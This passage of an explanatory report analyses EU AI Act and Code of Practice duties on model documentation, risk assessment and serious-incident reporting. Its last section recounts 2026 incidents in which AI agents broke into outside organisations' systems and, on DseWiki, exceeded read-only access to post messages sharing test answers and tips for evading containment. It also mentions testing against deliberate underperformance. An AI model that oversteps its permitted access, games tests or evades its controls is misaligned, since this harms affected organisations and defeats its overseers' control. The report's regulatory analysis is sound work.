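Providers can also withhold information to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. This is likely to cause the most difficulty with items that Annex XII expressly requires but many developers treat as secret, such as the number of parameters. Downstream providers can use the Commission's complaints channel to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

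### Copyright and the public summary of training content

Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect "opt-outs", through which rights holders exclude their works from text and data mining. The Act does not require the provider to publish this policy.

The provider must publish a summary of its training content, following a three-part template that the Commission released in July 2025.

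- General information includes the names of the provider and the model, the date when the model entered the EU market, the types of training data, their approximate size, and the latest date on which the provider collected data. Providers report size in broad bands. For text, the highest band is simply more than 10 trillion tokens.
- The list of data sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, material collected from websites, user data, and synthetic data made by other AI models. For websites, the provider must describe its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.
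- The section on data processing describes how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A newspaper can use the summary to see whether its website was a major source, but usually cannot find out whether the provider used a particular article. The provider must disclose that it has licensing agreements and what types of content they cover, but need not name the rights holders. The summary is also of limited use to safety researchers. It may show that the provider trained its model on another model's output, or describe in general terms how the provider removed illegal material, but it does not show whether the finished model can help someone build a weapon.

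### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of some open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not need an authorised representative. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

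The guidelines define these conditions strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with a very large number of users to obtain separate permission. A model also does not qualify if the provider charges for it. Developers often call models "open" even when their licences contain such restrictions, so many of these models may not qualify for the exemption.

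Even the provider of a fully open-source model must have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content, because nobody can reconstruct the training data by examining the parameters. The open-source exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot avoid the documentation duties by releasing its model openly.

### The additional duties for models with systemic risk

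Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
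- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights, where the harm could spread on a large scale through products that use the model. The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

Only the duty to report serious incidents requires the provider to disclose information without being asked. The other three govern its conduct, and the AI Office learns how well it has complied mainly from the technical documentation and its own enquiries. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice provides much of this detail, through the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report. Providers that follow neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard have to show the Commission that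 they comply by other adequate means. Following a harmonised standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

The table shows when each duty leads to disclosure under the Act itself.

| Duty | Models | Recipient | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | High-impact capabilities | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of knowing that the model will meet it |
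| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | All general-purpose models, except exempt open-source models | AI Office and national authorities | A request |
| Information on capabilities and limitations (Article 53, Annex XII) | All general-purpose models, except exempt open-source models | Downstream providers | A company's intention to integrate the model |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | No automatic recipient | None for disclosure |
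| Summary of training content (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | The public | Placing the model on the market |
| Evaluation and risk assessment (Article 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office, mainly through the technical documentation | A request |
| Serious incident report (Article 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Systemic risk | No automatic recipient | None for disclosure |

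### How little the public learns about safety

The Act does not require providers to publish a system card, the results of dangerous-capability tests, a risk assessment or an incident report. The main safety information it makes public is a list of the models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and update. The list identifies only which models belong to this upper tier, and it is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

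The voluntary Seoul commitments call for more public disclosure than the Act does, including of safety frameworks, but the AI Office can enforce the Act. In a dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Office could demand the developer's evaluation results, while parliamentarians and researchers would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 limits what the authorities can reveal. It requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. The authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

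artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* includes some important qualifications. The rule preserves the authorities' ability to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could alert the public to a dangerous model without releasing the whole file. It also refers to exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which protect journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. And it restricts the authorities, not the provider, which remains free to publish its own test results.

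The Commission can share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement and the exchange is necessary. AISI might not count as a regulatory authority, so it may have to ask developers for documents that the AI Office already holds.

### When the duties apply

The duties on providers and the confidentiality rule have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that places a new model on the market must comply immediately. For models placed on the market before that date, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, providers have until 2 August 2027.

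The extra time could also apply to some newer versions. Under the guidelines, further development by the same provider counts as part of the original model's life cycle, which begins with its main training run. A provider might therefore argue that an update released in 2026 is still a pre-August 2025 model if it comes from the same run, but could not argue this for a model from a new run. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record the reasons.

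## What must a developer tell the EU about a model's risks?

Most frontier developers meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A provider that follows the chapter gives the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the provider manages severe risks across its models, and the Model Report covers the risks, tests and safeguards of a particular model. The public gets at most a summary of each.

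### The Code is voluntary, but the duties are not

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance another way. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models.

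Signing does not guarantee that the AI Office will find a company compliant. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes one. Only harmonised standards create that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out.

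The Code also affects companies that have not signed it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs the Commission's view of the alternative methods these companies use. Such a company can expect officials to ask why its approach leaves out something in the Code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the firm William Fry think the final text leaves these companies in legal uncertainty.

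### Deadlines before and after a release

| Step | Deadline for a signatory |
|---|---|
| Approve the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing it on the market |
| Give the AI Office the Framework or an update | Within five business days of approving it |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before placing the model on the market |
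| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time the model enters the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving it |
| Renew the Model Report for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Review the Framework | At least every 12 months |

Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a planned training run on 1 February and releases the model on 1 September. It must approve its Framework by 1 March, so the AI Office should have it about a week later, almost six months before the release. The Model Report, which contains the test results, may not arrive until release day. It can come even later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for going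 ahead and any information about the model that materially changes the wider risks.

The Office does not have to approve either document, so the Code does not create a licensing system. The Code also does not guarantee officials time to read a Model Report before people start using the model.

### What the Framework must contain

The Framework describes the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk. It must also include:

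- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the reasons for choosing them, and the safeguards the company would need at each level of risk;
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached;
- the points during development and use, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which the company will run quick additional tests;
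- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model, and how;
- who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company will update the document.

The estimates go beyond the Seoul commitments, which do not include forecasts. The estimates can be ranges or probabilities, but the company must explain its assumptions. The AI Office can compare forecasts from several companies and prepare for a dangerous capability before any of those companies has it.

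The company may not redact the copy of the Framework it gives the AI Office. At least once a year it must review whether the Framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record any failures and the reasons for them. The Code requires the company to send the Framework and its updates, but not the review, so the Office may have to ask for the record of failures.

According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final Code leaves out much of the earlier detail about what a Framework should include and relies more on general principles. The law firm suggested that the Commission might hope companies will reach their own consensus. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a template based mainly on the Code, but following it does not guarantee compliance.

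### Identifying and testing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. But the company decides which of these its model poses and whether they are systemic.

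For each risk it identifies, the company describes how the harm could come about, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. The tests must be reproducible, and their results must reasonably reflect how the model behaves in actual use. Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do. If the concern is misuse by a skilled hacker, for example, they should give the model the kind of tools and additional training that such a person could provide. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days.

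The final estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Two companies could use the same word for very different levels of danger. GovAI finds a similar problem in reports on biological risk, where companies use different methods, baselines and formats.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. It normally defines a series of risk levels according to what a model can do. The levels must be measurable and include at least one that the company's current model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and people may find ways around safeguards. If a model fails the standard, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards or limiting or delaying the release, and then assess the risks again before proceeding.

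Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. She wants a public taxonomy of the choices companies make, such as what they count as "safe" and when they stop testing. The taxonomy would reveal these choices without dictating them.

Her criticism is stronger for the public than for the AI Office. Signatories must justify their standards in the Framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions, which the Office can request. But the Code provides no common scale, so even a detailed explanation may not show whether one company is more cautious than another.

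### When outsiders must test the model

Besides testing its model internally, a signatory must have outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and secure systems, and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management. They must also have enough time, computing power and access to the model, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

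The company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become important if few organisations have the necessary skills, and a company benefits from reading "qualified" narrowly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

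After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the similarity exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This could reveal problems that neither the company nor the AI Office would have published, although the company chooses the evaluators using criteria it writes itself.

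### The Model Report and the system card

The Model Report covers many of the same topics as a system card, but the Code sets the report's minimum contents, and the company cannot leave out unfavourable results. No common rule determines what goes into a system card. Some are more than a hundred pages long and others only a few, so the right-hand column describes common practice.

| Item | Model Report for the AI Office | Public system card |
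|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Architecture, capabilities, training method, data, versions, and actual and expected uses | Usually a general description, with little on architecture or data |
| Intended behaviour | The principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) | Sometimes included or published separately |
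| Test results | All results relevant to understanding systemic risks | Results that the company selects |
| Test methods | How the company ran and scored the tests, brought out capabilities and compared results with human performance | Often incomplete |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks | Examples that the company selects, if any |
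| Reasons for release | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, and conditions in which the case would fail | Often a conclusion with shorter reasons |
| Safeguards | All safety measures and their limitations | The main measures |
| Security | Which attackers the company wants to stop, and how | Usually brief |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports, the access evaluators had and why the company chose them, or why there were none | Sometimes a summary of findings |
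| Future plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how its abilities may change | Rarely included |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | At the company's discretion |

The random samples are especially useful because they let officials check the company's interpretation of a test. For example, a company might report that a model failed a hacking exercise, but officials could see from the sample that a software fault stopped the test halfway through. Five samples will not reveal every mistake, so the Office's right to ask for more is important.

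In the Model Report, a company must also explain whether it uses the model internally to develop, supervise or test other models. But it has to submit the report only when it places the model on the market, so it need not submit one for a powerful model that only its own staff use. The Office might still learn of such a model from the Framework or from the plans described in another model's report.

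### Lighter treatment for similar models

The Code excuses companies from some of this work when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk.

First, the company needs a safe reference model that it knows well, usually one of its own. The reference model must either have gone through the full process, including a Model Report, or have entered the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher on relevant quick tests, and if no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The company can disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

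A company with a qualifying model must still give the AI Office a Model Report justifying the comparison with the reference model, but it does not have to publish a summary of the report or use outside evaluators before or after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The rule for older models is generous, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code. But few of the newest frontier models could pass this comparison, because they are far more capable than those of mid-2025. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to pass.

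### What triggers an update

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The reason might be additional training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, or a better test that shows the first assessment was wrong. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

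A developer may also have to update its report after a serious incident or a near miss, even if it involved only a similar model. An accident at one company could therefore require its rivals to reconsider their reports. The Code sets separate deadlines, between two and fifteen days, for the first report of a serious incident.

Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk they have identified. Each update must explain what changed and why, so the AI Office can follow how the company's reasoning developed.

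### What companies must publish

A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary of its Framework if all its models count as similarly safe or safer.

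The condition can be read in two ways. A company could argue that publication is rarely necessary, because the AI Office already has the full documents. Researchers could reply that outsiders often find mistakes that companies and regulators miss, so publication usually helps to assess the risk. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better, since under the first the rule would have almost no effect. But the text does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, and it sets no deadline.

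The Seoul commitments are stricter than the Code on commercial secrets, because a company must weigh its secrets against the benefit of publication to society. The Code does not require that comparison, so a signatory can give the AI Office a thorough report and publish one with little detail without breaking the Code.

### Who answers for risk inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. It distinguishes four roles, and a company satisfies this part of the commitment if it fills them as follows, where appropriate to its risks:

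- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Senior executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also be in charge of research, products or other business that may create the risks.
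- A head of internal audit or similar person checks whether the system works and reports to the board or independent body.

Separating product and risk executives matters because a head of product usually wants to release the model. A company can choose a different arrangement if it assigns all four responsibilities clearly, and smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. A company must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns.

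The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the four roles, where it finds the most need for clarification. The study's interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and also draws on the surrounding text, related laws and the purpose of the rule. It applies the general principles of EU law that measures should be proportionate and that courts should read a rule so that it has a practical effect. The study then compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning the roles.

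The study is legal research with recommendations, so its interpretation does not bind companies or courts. It still carries some weight because it comes from the Commission department that includes the AI Office. A company that ignores the checklist would be wise to record why its own arrangement works equally well.

These rules make it easier to find out who was responsible for a decision, because the Framework must describe how the company has allocated the roles. But the Code does not require a named executive to certify that a Model Report is accurate. The company sets the procedures for who approves the report, and the company pays any fines under the AI Act's rules for providers.

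### How the text changed during drafting

Nine independent experts chaired or co-chaired the groups that wrote the safety chapter. They published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the final version was due in May but arrived in July, amid complaints from companies about the burden of EU digital rules.

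The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. The draft had separate commitments on public transparency, outside assessment and protection for staff who report risks. The final text makes publication one measure in a commitment on documentation. It still requires outside assessment, mainly in an appendix, but lists non-retaliation against staff as one example of a healthy risk culture. Companies must still obey EU whistleblower law, so this last change weakened the Code more than it weakened employees' legal protection.

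Industry commenters on the drafts asked the experts to accept alternatives to open access for evaluators, such as bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. The final text lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model, but still requires companies to give some evaluators free access. The commenters also asked for the Code to cover only models and not the products that other firms build with them. The final Code applies only to models, but companies must consider the products and software around a model when these could foreseeably affect its risks.

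Civil society groups were more concerned about which risks companies would have to report. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the first draft favoured catastrophic risks over more concrete harms. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face and several companies have been unable to rule out that their models could meaningfully help someone develop biological weapons.

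The final text did not resolve the underlying disagreement. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the text a compromise, because fundamental rights appear among the broad types of risk but barely feature in the four that every signatory must assess. For example, a signatory must include cyberattacks in its analysis, but after considering discrimination it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

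### Who signed and who refused

According to the Commission's list, 21 companies had signed the whole Code as of 1 August 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so many of these companies do not have to write a Model Report.

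Some signatories had done less under earlier promises. Mistral AI, for example, had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments, but the Code now requires one for any model with systemic risk that it provides. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work fits the Code.

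xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright rules as overreach and other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention five random samples or a six-month development plan. But the Act requires state-of-the-art testing without defining it, so a company that refuses the Code has less guidance on what will satisfy the AI Office and may well face more legal uncertainty.

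In August 2026, Meta was still absent from the list and xAI was only a partial signatory. The following month both joined a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That agreement is part of an American system of self-regulation and does not replace any duty under EU law. Meta has not promised to give the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model, so the Office may have to request the equivalent information. It may also have to do so for leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are also missing from the list, if they place models with systemic risk on the EU market.

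## Which AI incidents must be reported to the EU?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents caused little of the harm the Act lists, and lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report them.

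### The definition of a serious incident

A report must cover the incident and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
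- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the definition. If a hospital's AI tool recommends the wrong dose and a doctor gives it to a patient, the tool has contributed to any resulting harm even though a person made the final decision. But one of the four harms must occur. An agent's escape from a test environment is not one of them, and neither is a break-in that does no further damage. Near misses also fall outside the definition.

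The Act does not specify how much harm is "serious". The European Commission has drafted guidance on a similar duty in Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's criteria for property damage include the property's significance and how permanent the damage is, while environmental harm should be irreversible or long-lasting. Officials may well use similar criteria for incidents involving general-purpose models, but the draft does not cover them.

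The third item, on fundamental rights, could matter most for hacking incidents. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copied people's medical records from a hospital's server might cause a reportable breach without injuring anyone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that most of the attacks reported so far did not expose personal data.

The definition does not require the harm to happen in the EU. This could matter in cases like one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Europeans may be using the same model, but a company could argue that an accident outside the EU does not concern the AI Office. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, which Uuk summarises, suggest that the Commission considers the location relevant.

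### A definition written for systems

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A downstream provider often adds these components and may be the first to hear of any harm.

Read literally, the definition could excuse a model's provider from reporting whenever the failure lies in the model and not in a finished system. Article 55 would then have very little effect, so a court would probably extend the definition to incidents involving the provider's model. The Code of Practice already takes this approach, since its deadlines depend on whether a company's model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident.

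The wording causes less trouble for agents. An agent combines a model with software that lets it browse, run programs or send messages, so it is arguably a system even if nobody sells it. A bigger problem arises when the model itself is the target. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can use it without its safeguards, but no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has yet suffered any of the four harms.

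The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the events that signatories must report. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. The Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it only has to report incidents involving the Act's four harms.

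### The Code's deadlines

The Act sets no number of days for Article 55. The Code does, and the time allowed depends on the harm.

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

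A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. One likely reason is that an attack or a power failure can spread before officials hear about it.

The first report covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done or plans to do in response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, which should analyze the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

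The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm, because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. Taylor Wessing describes a similar starting point for high-risk systems under Article 73, where the provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

OpenAI's handling of the Australian breach shows why early, incomplete reports are useful. According to Fischer and Presta, the company took a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general enquiries inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Under the Code, a company that waited that long to report a serious cybersecurity breach would miss the deadline by more than three weeks.

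However, a company that monitors its agents poorly will find out about incidents late, so its deadlines will also start late. To help prevent this, the Code tells signatories to look for serious incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and research papers, and to make it easy for customers and others to report problems to them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Code also suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories. Two of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 happened in such places.

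### Three incidents at OpenAI

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public between July and September 2026. The most recent of them became public first.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was public by 22 July, when Forbes Romania published Pană's (2026) article about it, *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. OpenAI also reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

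The second case became public on 4 September, when researchers published an account of what OpenAI agents had done in May on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Thousands of them got around this restriction and left about 18,000 messages. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that they swapped answers to test questions and tips for evading the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

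A week later, on 11 September, other outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of shared software, also in May. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

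A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. On 7 September, when journalists asked about the website, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered, "We have indeed received an incident report." Deccan Chronicle, which carried a report by the news agency AFP, and The Brussels Times both took this to mean a report about DseWiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that case. Regnier did not name an incident in the quoted answer, and he may have meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv is probably right, because it covers each of the three cases separately, but the Commission has not published the reports that would settle the matter.

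Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met any of the Code's deadlines.

### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Anthropic and Google had similar accidents. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer, and the company published a report on it. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed an Article 55 report, which is separate from the voluntary documents.

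Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise. Fischer and Presta write that an outside laboratory was running the test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked it for comment. Google may have reported the incident to the AI Office earlier without the public knowing, because Article 55 reports are confidential, but neither source establishes whether it did.

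Anthropic and Google both signed the Code, so if their incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, each company had five days to report. The Brussels Times mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, which have not signed. If the Act covered their models, they would have to report "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days.

### Was a report due?

The table shows how the Act and the Code apply to OpenAI's three cases, assuming that the Act covers models in testing. Some lawyers dispute that assumption.

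| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A break-in at another company, with no reported deaths or injuries | Four days without new registrations, and more than 500 malicious files to remove | About 18,000 unauthorised messages on a public website |
| When OpenAI knew | By 22 July at the latest | By 12 September at the latest | Weeks before 5 September |
| Was a report due? | Probably under the Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Disputed under the Act's own list | Unclear. It depends on what the agents did and how serious the disruption was | Probably not |
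| Did OpenAI report? | Yes | No, as of 18 September | Accounts conflict, but probably not |

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest case for a duty to report, because the agents broke into a company's systems and OpenAI has signed a Code that explicitly covers cyberattacks. Counting from 22 July, the five-day reporting period ended on 27 July. It would have ended earlier if OpenAI knew of the break-in before it became public.

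The RubyGems case is less clear. A four-day interruption is reversible, so it would not meet the Act's test for critical infrastructure even if a software registry counted as such. The cost of the clean-up might count as harm to property if a regulator decided it was serious. The Code's cybersecurity category fits better if the researchers are right that the agents tried to exploit a flaw, and less well if OpenAI's account is right. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role from the researchers on 11 September, a five-day deadline would have passed on 16 September, two days before Euractiv published its article.

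Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting. It adds that the Hugging Face incident seems to be OpenAI's worst known one, so the company may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

Hennis could not match the DseWiki incident to any harm on the Act's list. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and unwanted messages on a little-used website are far from serious damage to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI, if it did report the incident, chose to report more than the law required because it had just admitted that it needed to disclose more. The Code makes this easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording may reassure a company about how the AI Office will treat its report, but it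 would not stop the victim of a break-in from suing.

DseWiki is also the clearest example of what a test based on harm can miss. The agents did almost no damage, yet thousands of them disobeyed their instructions and shared ways to avoid control. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess. An official assessing that risk would probably learn more from the DseWiki messages than from many incidents that caused measurable damage.

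OpenAI could also point out that all three incidents happened before the Commission could enforce the duty, and that some of the models involved might be old enough to qualify for the extra time until August 2027. Neither point would help much with an incident that involved a new model and that the company still had not reported after enforcement began.

### The Hugging Face case and the next one

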